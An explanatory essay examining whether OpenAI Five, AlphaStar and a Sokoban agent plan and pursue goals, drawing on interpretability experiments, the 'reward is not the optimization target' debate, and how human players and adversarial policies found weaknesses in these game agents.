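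A hero might place a ward, an item that reveals part of the map, three minutes before it exposes an ambush. With a long enough horizon, training can credit the placement for what followed. The next time the hero is in a similar place, the network can respond by placing a ward without foreseeing an ambush, because training has already accounted for the delay.

The way OpenAI Five learned makes it quite plausible that it repeated what had paid off rather than pursued victory. Raiman and colleagues point out that each update traced errors back through the network for only 16 decisions, or 2.1 seconds of play. Credit for later events came through the value function, which predicted future reward. If taking a tower raised the predicted reward, the decisions just before it became more likely. The value function also learned to predict more reward in the positions that led there, so earlier decisions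 then received credit too. An action could therefore become common because of an event minutes later, even though no single update linked the two.

The longer horizon also gave more weight to winning, which OpenAI's shaped reward otherwise discounted heavily. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a reward that corresponded more closely to winning.

### Reading forecasts from OpenAI Five's memory

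Raiman and colleagues reasoned that if OpenAI Five kept to a plan for a minute or more, its memory should contain information about that plan. They trained small neural networks, which they called hidden state decoders, to predict from this memory what would happen later in the game. The predictions included gold, kills, deaths, places a hero would reach, and buildings that either team would destroy.

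For an event such as destroying a tower, the decoder learned to predict the label

$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\, x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the event is about to happen and 0 otherwise. The label is 1 just before the event and shrinks by a factor of $\gamma = 1 - 1/900$ for each step further back. At OpenAI Five's pace of 7.5 decisions a second, it is about 0.78 half a minute before the event and 0.47 a minute and a half before.

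The training data came in 34-second slices, and most of these events happened after the slice ended. In place of the missing outcomes, Raiman and colleagues used the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice, much as a value function learns from its own later predictions.

Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games, using memory states from different stages of OpenAI Five's training. Memory states from later versions allowed correct forecasts further ahead, and the researchers report evidence that the agents planned 30 to 90 seconds in advance. Forecasts of which buildings a hero's own team would take stopped improving after about 10,000 versions of the network, while forecasts of the enemy's successes kept improving until the end, at 56,000.

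They also examined the forecasts during the two games against OG. In the first game, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to complete it. By then the forecast included towers inside the enemy base, which the team attacked 29 seconds later.

In the second game, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map. After 27 seconds the heroes had reached it, and the decoders now also predicted an attack on a tower on the left of the enemy's base. An enemy hero came to defend that tower 36 seconds later, and the decoders stopped predicting that the attack would continue.

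The decoders had learned which memory states tend to precede the fall of a tower, and they could have learned that defended towers usually survive a little longer. Their estimate of an attack could therefore have fallen when the defender arrived, as any knowledgeable spectator's would, even if the network had not made a plan and then abandoned it.

### Why a successful forecast is not enough

A decoder shows that information is present in the network's memory, but not that the network uses it to choose actions. In OpenAI Five, there is another good reason for the information to be there.

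The same memory also fed the value function, which predicted future reward. Towers, gold, kills and deaths all affected that reward, so the memory needed to hold information about them even if the action outputs didn't use it. Training had therefore already pushed the memory to help predict most of what the decoders predicted.

*Reward Is Not Enough*, an essay on how brains and machines assign credit, explains why a system would keep forecasting and acting somewhat separate. In its example, a man called Ned has a bad experience with a spider while camping. It's useful if this makes him less keen on camping, but it would be bad if it also made his visual system less likely to recognise spiders, even though recognising one came just before the bad experience. The essay therefore describes actor-critic learning as having one part that learns to get reward and another that learns to be accurate.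 OpenAI Five's value function was the second kind of part, but it shared a memory with the part that chose actions.

Forecasts of enemy successes kept improving for longer than forecasts about the hero's own team, but the hero doesn't intend an enemy's attack on a tower. The memory evidently held forecasts about the game in general, so a forecast of the hero's own attack isn't necessarily an intention.

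Raiman and colleagues also trained decoders to predict deaths. In one case, the predicted chance of death rose sharply as enemies closed in on a hero, who then narrowly escaped. The network may have detected the danger and fled because of it, or the approaching enemies may have separately caused both the prediction and a learned response of running away.

Raiman and colleagues don't report a comparison with decoders that saw only the game's observations, which would have helped to show how much the memory added. Their comparison between early and late versions of the network partly makes up for this, since even an untrained network passes on some information about the position. The decoders also had several layers, so they could have computed some of the forecasts from simpler information in the memory.

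To find out whether the forecast affects play, a researcher would have to change it without changing the game. If a pattern in the memory means "attack the top tower", replacing it with the pattern for the middle tower should send the heroes to the middle. If they still go to the top, the policy doesn't use the forecast that the decoder found.

### How researchers tested for planning in Sokoban

Researchers have done this in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a program that had learned to move four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. Like AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, it was model-free, which means its designers did not give it a model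 to predict how the game would respond to its actions.

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does.

They began with decoders, as Raiman and colleagues had, but used much simpler ones. For each square of the board, one decoder predicted whether the agent would later step onto it, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and in which direction. Each decoder had only 160 parameters and only added up weighted inputs, so it had little ability to compute a plan itself. Decoders given the agent's internal state predicted far better than equivalent decoders given the board.

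Bush and colleagues drew these predictions on the board, and the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes the agent's first route was blocked and a longer one replaced it. The predicted routes became more accurate when the researchers gave the agent extra time to compute by making it stand still for its first five moves.

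They then changed the plan. They designed puzzles with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. At each square on the short route, they added the pattern for "never" to the agent's internal state. At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for moving that way. They tested 200 puzzles in which the agent itself had two routes, and another 200 in which a box did. This is how often the agent solved the puzzle by the long route:

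| Layer of the network changed | Agent's route: plan patterns | Agent's route: random patterns | Box's route: plan patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| Second | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| Third | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The random patterns were about as large as the real ones, so disturbing the network does not by itself explain the result. The random patterns' success rates varied a lot, which makes the weakest case, a box's route in the first layer, less convincing. The effect on the agent's own route is very clear.

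*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later identified parts of the mechanism in a similar Sokoban network. Particular groups of values stored the direction the agent would push a box from each square. The connections between these groups encoded how each push changes a box's position, which amounts to part of a model of the game. Obstacles produced negative values that spread back along a route and erased its last few steps, so another route could replace it.

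So reinforcement learning can produce a planner even when nobody designs one. This makes planning in OpenAI Five more plausible, but planning is much easier to find in Sokoban, where the player sees the whole board, nothing is random, and there is no opponent. The Sokoban network also ran three rounds of internal computation before every move, and its memory, unlike OpenAI Five's, was laid out like the board, with a set of values for each square.

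Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a version without the extra rounds, in a different type of network, and in a small version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

If this experiment were run on OpenAI Five and changing the memory redirected an attack from one tower to another, we would know that the network planned its attacks. We would still not know whether it planned to take the tower in order to win or as an end in itself, because OpenAI rewarded it both for taking towers and for winning.

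### What AlphaStar did when given a strategy

Training rewarded AlphaStar's main agents for following the strategy in z as well as for winning. The software picked z at random, regardless of what the current opponent was doing, so an agent that pursued only victory would have had little reason to follow it.

Suppose z specifies an air strategy and the opponent has already built strong air defences. The agent would have a better chance of winning if it changed its plan, but would earn more pseudo-reward if it continued. AlphaStar's training rewarded both winning and following z, so whether the agent learned to switch depended on the sizes of the rewards and how much the plan hurt its chances of winning.

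We can't say without qualification that AlphaStar's main agents had the single aim of victory, because the same network, in the same position, could favour different buildings depending on z. This could be described as z giving the network a temporary goal, or equally as the network having learned a different set of responses for each z. A useful experiment would be to give AlphaStar a z whose strategy loses badly to a particular opponent and measure how soon, if ever, it drops the plan.

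In Tencent's smaller reproduction of AlphaStar, changing z, the plan given to the agent, affected the main agent less and less as training continued. This is what we would expect if the reward for winning gradually overrode the reward for following the plan. But it could also be because the agent's strategies had narrowed, leaving it unable to follow most plans well.

On Battle.net, AlphaStar had no z to follow, so its play there is better evidence of what it did without that guidance. But its weights had been trained partly with the pseudo-rewards and the KL penalty. If it opened with a standard human build order, it may have done so because the build order was good or because training had rewarded such openings for weeks.

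### Does reinforcement learning produce agents that want reward?

Researchers also disagree about what to expect from reinforcement learning in general. In 2021, David Silver, one of AlphaStar's developers, published "Reward is enough" with Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton. They proposed that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), which introduces an interview with Sutton, describes this as a hypothesis about what may be enough to *understand* intelligence.

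The answer depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent includes the training software, then OpenAI Five worked to increase reward, since the software kept changing the network in whatever direction seemed to earn more. The network that played OG was the product of this training, but it received no reward during the match, and its weights did not change.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) draws a similar distinction in biology. Evolution favours only reproductive success, but the animals it produces pursue food, water, company and sex, and they don't need to represent reproduction as a goal. By analogy, a policy selected for winning might pursue towers, safety and gold, each in its own circumstances.

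Their main objection to Silver's hypothesis is that a single number can't represent every way of balancing several goals. Suppose one style of play scores 10 for gold and 0 for towers, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 for each. If gold has weight $w$ and towers have weight $1-w$, the three styles earn $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. One of the first two always earns at least 5, so the balanced style never earns the most under any choice of weights, even if it is the one the designer wants.

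OpenAI Five's reward was a weighted sum of this kind, with about twenty items. The objection is weaker for AlphaStar's main reward, because winning a game is a single goal. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a tightly constrained task such as Go may have a single, clear objective.

In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner calls a trained agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Such an agent doesn't have to contain an explicit idea of reward.

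Turner argues that policy-gradient training won't usually produce agents that aim at reward itself. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to good results, and early in training those computations are about the task. Training could strengthen a computation aimed at reward only if the network already had one. Turner gives the example of a robot that learns to put away rubbish in a blue room. Nobody expects it to put rubbish away in order to be near blue walls, and Turner sees no better reason to expect it to do so in order to get reward.

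Some reinforcement learning methods are proven to find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner points out that the proofs rely on conditions that large agents don't meet, such as trying every possible action. AlphaStar couldn't have done this because it had around 10<sup>26</sup> possible actions at each step.

The strongest disagreement is about how widely the argument applies. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a 2024 post, asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter. It reports a reply by the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Gwern's claim is most convincing for programs like MuZero, which choose each move by predicting the consequences of different actions and calculating which will lead to the most reward.

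But Turner's essay covers only model-free policy-gradient methods, the kind that trained both game programs, so Gwern's objection doesn't directly apply to them. The Sokoban results complicate this distinction, because if model-free training can build a planner inside the network, we can't tell what a network computes just from knowing that its training algorithm was model-free.

The two sides may also be answering different questions. In comments below the essay, Turner describes disagreeing with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio after Bengio gave a talk that presented trained agents as maximising reward. One commenter suggested there had been a misunderstanding, since training searches for a policy with high reward even if the policy it finds doesn't aim for reward. Turner replied that Bengio had been talking about the trained policies. Another reader agrees with Turner in a review that reward-seeking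 doesn't follow by definition, but thinks some forms of it are very likely in practice.

*Commentary on AGI safety from first principles* quotes a passage by Richard Ngo, who writes about AI risk. Ngo gives AlphaStar and OpenAI Five as probable examples of agents that achieve what their designers wanted without understanding what that is. He compares these agents to insects, whose instincts let them build complex societies that no insect understands.

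Ngo is right to say "probably". Raiman and colleagues' results weaken the comparison slightly, because OpenAI Five's memory held information about what would happen a minute later. But predicting that a tower will fall is much less than understanding that towers matter because the goal is to destroy the enemy's ancient.

### Which of these claims can the games settle?

Both programs played well over thousands of decisions without a built-in hierarchy of goals, which many researchers had thought an agent would need. Whatever the networks were calculating, ordinary reinforcement learning was enough to produce coherent play over many minutes.

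AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are also clear counterexamples to the idea that an agent trained on reward must, by definition, be trying to get reward. Neither network received its reward as an input or needed to represent reward in order to play. This doesn't establish Turner's broader prediction. A network that plays StarCraft can't interfere with the software that calculates its reward, so it never faces the choice that would show whether it was a reward optimiser.

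For AlphaStar without a z, winning and earning the main reward were the same event, so no position in the game can show which one the agent was pursuing. OpenAI Five allows a better test because its shaped reward could favour delaying a certain win to collect more gold. A researcher could save positions where this happens and check whether the agent delays the win, which would show that it isn't aiming only at victory.

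If the agent finishes the game, the result is harder to interpret. Training games ended when a team destroyed the ancient, so an agent could have learned to attack an exposed ancient without understanding why. The zero-embedding episode complicates the interpretation further, because it suggests that training could leave a policy slightly worse at winning than it might have been, whatever its goal.

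A better test would put the agent in unfamiliar positions and alter its network's memory. The positions would show whether the agent can find a new way to win when its usual one fails, and altering the memory would show whether it finds it by predicting the result. Neither team reported such an experiment, but human players did create unfamiliar positions when they stopped playing like the programs' training opponents.

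## What happened when opponents played in unfamiliar ways?

At a tournament in August 2017, OpenAI's one-against-one Dota bot won 6–0 against Sumail, the top player of that format, who called it unbeatable. OpenAI also let visitors play more than 1,000 games against it and try to win by any means they liked. OpenAI reports that three kinds of attack worked.

In the strangest of the three methods used against the bot, the player approached the bot's creeps just as they appeared and got dozens of them to give chase around the map. The creeps no longer fought, and the bot's tower slowly fell. Other players bought two items that made them much faster than the bot at the start, killed it early and used the lead to kill it again. The third method, landing three to five difficult spells in quick succession, relied more on skill than trickery.

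The bot had trained against itself, so it had probably never met an opponent who led its creeps away. OpenAI expected to fix such problems by including these tactics in training. More varied training games had also stopped a test player from repeatedly beating the bot. But the company wrote that the five-against-five game would need a system that could handle "totally weird and wacky situations".

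### The losses at The International in 2018

An early version of OpenAI Five lost both its games against professionals at The International in August 2018, to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming in 51 minutes and to a group of Chinese stars in 45. In both games it kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes, according to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018).

OpenAI Five was strong in fights, so the professionals beat it mostly in other parts of the game. It got about as many kills as the humans but rarely as much gold, and it fell behind when it had to move around the map and take objectives (PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* (2018)). Both human teams also trapped its heroes in places it couldn't get them out of.

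The conditions had also changed, and a third party chose the heroes. OpenAI had replaced the heroes' private couriers, which the program's aggressive style relied on, with a single courier, and had trained the program that way for only six days. OpenAI didn't think the courier change caused the losses and blamed too little training, bugs and the remaining scripts, but two games are too few to establish the cause.

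The version that played OG eight months later won 99.9% of its games against the 2018 version. OG still tried to exploit its supposed weaknesses with an unorthodox line-up that included Riki, a hero who can turn invisible (WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*), but this didn't work. In a Reddit discussion of the match, Gwern pointed out that OG never challenged the program enough to show whether it still played badly when behind.

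### OpenAI Five against the public

OpenAI then let anyone play against the program from 18 to 21 April 2019 in an event called Arena. Berner and colleagues wanted to know whether creative play could beat it consistently, which they couldn't learn from the match against OG. The AI researcher Alex Irpan (2019) fully expected somebody to find a "cheese" strategy, a gimmick that the program would struggle with.

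OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them, losing 42 games to 29 teams. However, 3,140 of its 7,215 wins were games that the humans abandoned, sometimes straight after an unfavourable draft. Without those games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

The first human win came after 459 games, just over six hours in. The 115 people who beat the program were very good players, with an average rating of 6,500, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. In 2017, OpenAI said 99.99% of Dota players were rated below 7,500.

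One team won ten games in a row. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how:

- The players avoided team fights and attacked buildings in lanes where OpenAI Five's heroes weren't, which is called split-pushing.
- They killed the enemy creeps before these reached their base. Buildings in Dota are much harder to damage when no attacking creeps are nearby, so OpenAI Five's heroes couldn't easily break in.
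- They used invisibility to attack buildings and escape.
- They bought items that do extra damage to buildings, and destroyed the ancient quickly once it was exposed. The program was slow to defend it.

In Vice's *We Will Win*, Greg Brockman of OpenAI similarly recommended building up resources, using every weakness and never giving the program a fair fight.

The team that won ten games in a row could clearly beat OpenAI Five repeatedly. Teams with at least one win won 24% of their games, and a team with that chance in each game would win ten in a row about once in 1.6 million attempts. A team must win about 93% of the time to have even odds of such a streak, so OpenAI Five was probably the underdog against this team, at least during those ten games. Only a handful of teams won even two games in a row.

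Brockman told GamesBeat that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that hand-written bots suffer from. That seems right, since a simple trick would have spread through the forums where players shared their discoveries, and weaker teams would have started winning. But Arena lasted only four days. It was also restricted to 17 heroes, and a commenter in Gwern's discussion argued that these didn't include the heroes best suited to split-pushing.

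The humans had an advantage because OpenAI had frozen the network before the event. "They are not learning, but we humans are," wrote the Swedish player Niklas "Wagamama" Högström. Training on the Arena games would have made little difference, though. Partway through the event, an OpenAI team member said in a Reddit question session that Arena had produced less play than about one minute of training.

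OpenAI Five's training opponents help explain the weakness. It was extremely good at attacking as a group of five, and so was every opponent it trained against. A developer in the same session said this made it greatly undervalue group attacks against humans, who defend less well. It probably also saw few opponents who refused to fight, hid and went for undefended buildings. Some of its other failures came from using scripts to buy consumable items, including those that reveal invisible enemies. The network therefore couldn't buy more of them when an invisible enemy attacked.

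### MaNa's win over AlphaStar

Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz lost all five of his games against AlphaStar in December 2018, then won a live game on 24 January 2019 against the camera-restricted prototype. According to DeepMind, the prototype had trained for seven days.

Komincz used a warp prism, a flying transport, to carry units into AlphaStar's base and pull them out again. AlphaStar could have built a Phoenix, which can shoot down aircraft. Instead, it chased the prism with three Oracles, which can't attack flying units, as a reader points out in a comment on Korzekwa's article about comparing AlphaStar with humans. Meanwhile, Komincz scouted carefully and built an army of Immortals, which beat AlphaStar's mass of Stalkers (*AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019)).

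Players on that forum disagreed about why he won. Some blamed the camera. Others thought Komincz knew better what to expect, or that this agent was simply weaker. One game isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the camera doesn't explain the Oracles very well, because AlphaStar had evidently located the prism. Several players thought the real problem was that it responded to the prism the same way every time. One suggested that its training opponents had mostly not made big changes of plan mid-game, so it had never needed to respond to one.

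In this game, Komincz could also use the prism to test the same agent's response repeatedly. He hadn't had that opportunity in December, when he played a different agent in each game.

### Why AlphaStar's rating doesn't measure this

The anonymous tests on Battle.net in 2019 gave people little chance to do what Komincz did, because the matchmaking system chose the opponents. In the test halfway through training, AlphaStar lost its anonymity after 50 games, so Vinyals and colleagues spread the final test's games over several accounts. They wanted to estimate the program's strength under roughly constant conditions. They also treated the games as independent in their calculation, which would be wrong if players learned from one game how to win the next.

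A serious weakness could easily go unnoticed in this kind of test. Suppose one opponent in a hundred uses a strategy that always beats AlphaStar. With 30 games per race in the final test, the agent for a given race has only a 26% chance of facing that strategy at all, and if it does, it loses a single game. But a player who knew the strategy and could play AlphaStar repeatedly would win every game.

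Vinyals and colleagues released the replays of these games, so people could look for weaknesses. The same reader who described the Oracles says the agents on Battle.net made similar mistakes, scouted little and rarely changed their army in response to the opponent. This is one player's impression, but the agents beat most of the strong players they met.

### Testing strategies that were not in the league

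DeepMind tested its main agents internally against unfamiliar play by having them play 160 games against each of 17 agents that followed hand-picked strategies outside the league. The main agents did better as training went on.

The published measure is crude, however. It counts how many of the 17 pairings ended with more than 80 wins out of 160 games. (According to the figure's caption, these are wins by the 17 agents and the count rose, but according to the main text, the main agents improved, so the caption apparently has the two sides reversed.) By this measure, a main agent has dealt with a strategy even if it loses 79 of the 160 games.

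The strategies weren't very unusual either, since both sides had learned from human games. None of the 17 agents was trained to beat the finished AlphaStar.

### Attacks on Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to find weaknesses in a frozen copy of KataGo, a self-taught Go program that plays far better than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although amateurs could beat it. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late. Strong human players learned to use the same tactic without a computer's help.

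This surprised people who thought of Go as solved. In 2019, a commenter in Gwern's discussion had contrasted Dota with Go, where no one had found flaws in AlphaGo. The commenter suggested that searching ahead protected AlphaGo, but KataGo also searches ahead.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against these attacks: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three.

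AlphaStar's league also went through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, so the Go results are another reason to suspect that the main agents still had weaknesses when the main exploiters stopped beating them. Nobody has published a comparable attack on the final AlphaStar, with a new adversary and plenty of time, so we don't know how it would do against one.

### Bad at winning, or not trying to win?

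AlphaStar may have been trying to win even when it built Oracles, although a person who wanted to win would surely have built a Phoenix. KataGo aims to win about as clearly as a program can, since it chooses moves by searching ahead for positions with a high estimated chance of winning. It still loses to the ring because its estimates are wrong there.

Some odd behaviour comes from missing information rather than bad judgement. Early versions of OpenAI Five walked into shrapnel, a spell that damages everyone in an area, and walked out again once they were hurt. OpenAI explains that the network's inputs didn't include the affected area, so it could detect the spell only from its falling health. An agent rewarded only for winning might have done the same with the same inputs.

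The network's predictions while it was making the mistake are more useful evidence. OpenAI Five estimated its chance of winning during play as well as in the draft. In the first game against OG, it estimated a 95% chance when most spectators thought the game was even, and then won a decisive fight. OpenAI could run the same network on the ten games that one team won in a row and see what happened to the estimate as OpenAI Five's ancient became exposed.

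If the network's estimate of its chances of winning stayed high, the estimate was wrong, and the network could still have been trying to win. If the estimate fell sharply, researchers could restart the game from that moment, manually send the heroes home and see whether this saved the ancient. If it did, and the network had kept attacking elsewhere despite a low estimate, its actions weren't following that estimate. That would be good evidence for trained responses, though the network might not have learned that going home would help.

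DeepMind could restart Komincz's game with a Phoenix already built for AlphaStar. If AlphaStar sent it after the prism, that would suggest the agent could use a Phoenix and had only failed to build one. If it left the Phoenix idle and kept chasing with Oracles, then building one was not the only missing step. DeepMind could also check whether the agent's predicted result got worse each time the prism returned. Repeating the same response while predicting a loss would be evidence that the agent was not aiming to win, but repeating it while predicting a win would tell us little.

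More varied training games fixed weaknesses in the one-against-one bot, but retraining the agent wouldn't show whether it plans ahead, because practice can improve a planner's forecasts as well as teach a new response.

Success in unfamiliar games is hard to interpret too. OpenAI Five had trained only with copies of itself, but during Arena it also played 34,466 games with human teammates, and OpenAI was surprised at how easily it could cooperate with them. It may have understood that the humans could help it win, or they may have resembled its usual teammates closely enough for its usual responses to work.

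## How much of the skill can be credited to each ingredient?

Nobody can calculate from the published experiments what percentage of AlphaStar's skill came from its reward, its human data or its league, because how much each one added depended on which others were already there.

### Why the gains don't add up

In the ablation runs of Vinyals and colleagues, reinforcement learning added 84 Elo points to the supervised policy, or 604 with the KL penalty and the statistic z. This table treats the penalty and z as one package:

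| | Without the KL penalty and z | With both |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supervised policy, no reinforcement learning | 936 | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from human starting weights | 1,020 | 1,540 |

The 936 in the right-hand column was deduced rather than measured. Without reinforcement learning, the penalty has no drift to prevent and there are no pseudo-rewards to learn from, so the package can't change the policy.

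If we add reinforcement learning first, we credit it with 84 points and the package with 520. If we add the package first, we credit it with nothing and reinforcement learning with all 604. The Shapley value, a rule economists sometimes use to divide a joint gain, averages over every possible order and gives 344 points to reinforcement learning and 260 to the package. That split is only a convention and doesn't describe anything that happened in training. The extra 520 points appeared only when both were used. Human data kept useful strategies available, and reinforcement learning selected among them by rewarding wins.

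Even the Shapley value needs a result for every combination of ingredients. Human starting weights, the KL penalty, z and the exploiters can each be present or absent, which makes 16 versions of the reinforcement learning agent. DeepMind published ratings for five of them, plus one with only half the exploiters. OpenAI tested even less of its system this way. Berner and colleagues say they settled many details, including some large ones, without full ablations because experiments cost so much.

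An ingredient that helps one system may hold back another. In Tencent's TStarBot-X, the supervised agent was weaker than AlphaStar's and sometimes lost to players in Platinum, a middling league. Han and colleagues concluded that keeping the main agent close to this supervised agent slowed its progress. They added a second KL term, which pulled the main agent towards a copy of itself from about 12 hours earlier, and it then improved much faster. They didn't report a run without the pull towards the supervised agent, so their explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

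DeepMind's ablations also cover only part of the improvement. With every ingredient included, the agent finished 888 Elo points above the supervised policy. On Battle.net, the Protoss agent gained 2,668 MMR points over league training. Dividing each gain by the constant in its rating formula (400 for Elo, 568 for MMR) puts them on a common scale, at 2.2 and 4.7. The comparison is rough because the opponents were different, but the ablations seem to have reproduced about half of the gain. The other half came with much longer training, where the ingredients may have mattered in different proportions.

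### Final skill, speed of learning and style

People who disagree about credit are sometimes talking about different outcomes, which are easy to tell apart in the game of Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from self-play, and it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random weights and used no human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee.

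That result doesn't isolate the effect of human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and a simpler search. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it had the same kind of network and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and used some hand-written features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

DeepMind also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design only to imitate human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did and started out as the stronger player, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day. In Go, human data gave an early advantage and a more human style but did not raise the final level of play.

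Unlike AlphaStar, AlphaGo Zero searched ahead before every move, and training pushed its network towards the moves that the search selected, so the network had something better to copy at each step. It also had far less to explore. Go has about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns per game, according to Berner and colleagues, while AlphaStar chose among 10<sup>26</sup> actions thousands of times per game.

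For AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, the evidence ties the ingredients to these outcomes:

| Ingredient | Final skill | Speed of learning | Style of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for winning | Took AlphaStar from good amateur play to Grandmaster, together with the league and human data | Slow without other help in Dota | Depends on the opponents |
| Shaped reward | Unclear, since the win-only runs were small | Clearly faster | Probably some effect, but untested |
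| Human replays | Large effect in ten-billion-step runs, unknown in longer ones | Large head start | Clear effect, since z can change the strategy |
| Past opponents and exploiters | Exploiters added 284 Elo points; past opponents mostly prevented forgetting | Training only on past opponents was slow | Exploiters tried more combinations of units |

Style is the hardest outcome to credit, partly because chance can influence it too. The attempts to rebuild AlphaStar give some examples.

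### Rebuilding AlphaStar with less computing power

The Beijing company inspir.ai trained the program StarCraft Commander (SCC) to play Terran using imitation, a KL penalty, z and a league, under conditions similar to AlphaStar's 2018 matches. In *SCC*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2020) tested how much human data the imitation stage needed. With 4,638 replays, the network's best win rate against the built-in Elite bot was slightly above 70%. With all 105,034 replays, it was about the same until the team doubled the batch size.

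The skill of the players mattered more. A network trained on 17,173 replays from players rated above 5,300 won about 85% of its games, around ten percentage points more than one trained on a similar number from players above 4,300. This is compatible with the finding of Mathieu and colleagues that many ordinary games beat a few excellent ones, because their excellent set was much smaller than their ordinary one, while SCC's two sets were nearly the same size. Wang and colleagues suspect that so few replays were enough because of their network design, since earlier versions had done worse with more data. If so, the network design deserves some of the credit, along with reward, human data and opponents.

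SCC's main agents finished more than 1,500 Elo points above its supervised policy. That figure is probably not comparable with AlphaStar's 888, because the SCC team added up the gaps between consecutive versions. That total can grow even when an agent is only cycling through strategies that beat one another.

Tests against other opponents are better evidence that SCC improved. SCC did all its reinforcement learning in Terran-against-Terran games on one map. Its win rate still rose from 8% for the supervised policy to 100% against a cheating built-in Protoss bot, on a map that appeared in neither the replays nor the league. In June 2020, SCC beat two top professionals, TIME and TooDming, 2–0 each.

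Each SCC agent learned from about 800 steps a second, compared with 50,000 for AlphaStar. The longest-trained main agent therefore processed about four billion steps in 58 days, fewer than the ten billion in each of DeepMind's ablation runs. SCC had an easier task, with one race, one map and no tests on Battle.net. Still, its results make it hard to credit professional-level StarCraft play simply to an enormous number of games.

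SCC's defence against the reaper rush, an early attack that people often use, shows how the ingredients can combine in a single skill. Exploiters rewarded only for winning struggled to discover this attack and carry it out well. The team therefore started some exploiters from the current main agent and also rewarded them for following a particular z from human games. These exploiters learned the rush, and the main agent learned to stop it, even when people used it. It makes little sense to give each ingredient a third of the credit, because human data supplied the attack, the league supplied an opponent that used it, and the reward for winning trained the main agent to stop it.

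Two of SCC's three main agents started from the same supervised policy, but they joined the league about 15 days apart and developed different styles of play. Against TIME, SCC built masses of Vikings, aircraft that can land and fight as ground units. Human players had seldom done this, but some adopted it afterwards. Starting from human play evidently didn't limit SCC to common human strategies.

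Human data did not guarantee variety either. Han and colleagues found that in AlphaStar's public games, its Zerg agent relied on the same four units (Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens) in all its matches against other Zerg players, even though AlphaStar had far more replays and computing power than TStarBot-X.

Another reconstruction, DI-star, played Zerg and also began with imitation. Its developer, SenseTime (2022), says it matched top professionals after five weeks and 100 million games. The project's description, which the software directory Ecosyste.ms reproduces, rates the supervised model at Diamond level and the model after reinforcement learning at Master or Grandmaster. It also lists four reinforcement-learning models that favour different strategies, such as Mutalisks or an early Roach attack. DI-star is further evidence that imitation followed by reinforcement learning works,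 but these results don't separate the effects of the two.

### Could reward and scale have been enough?

Berner and colleagues say the key ingredient in OpenAI Five was scaling up existing reinforcement learning methods. They used a standard algorithm, and the agent mostly played against its current version. Their batches were 50 to 150 times larger than AlphaGo's, their network was 20 times larger, and they trained for 25 times as long.

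Honor of Kings, a mobile game similar to Dota, is another example. In 2020, researchers at Tencent trained a program to play it with 40 heroes, more than twice as many as OpenAI Five played, and it won 40 of 42 matches against professionals. It learned from self-play and a shaped reward, with separate value estimates for things like collecting resources, kills, damage, attacking buildings and winning. Imitation was also useful, although the program imitated other networks rather than people. The researchers first trained several networks on fixed teams of heroes, then trained a single network to imitate them, and finally continued with reinforcement learning.

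Both programs had shaped rewards, so neither shows whether an unshaped reward would have been enough. The best evidence that an unshaped reward can be enough comes from Diplomacy, a board game about conquering Europe. Players write orders for their armies and fleets and reveal them simultaneously, and a turn often allows more than 10<sup>20</sup> combinations of orders. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA with no human data and no shaped reward. In a two-player version, it scored 87% over 26 games against top players, or 78% after a correction for luck.

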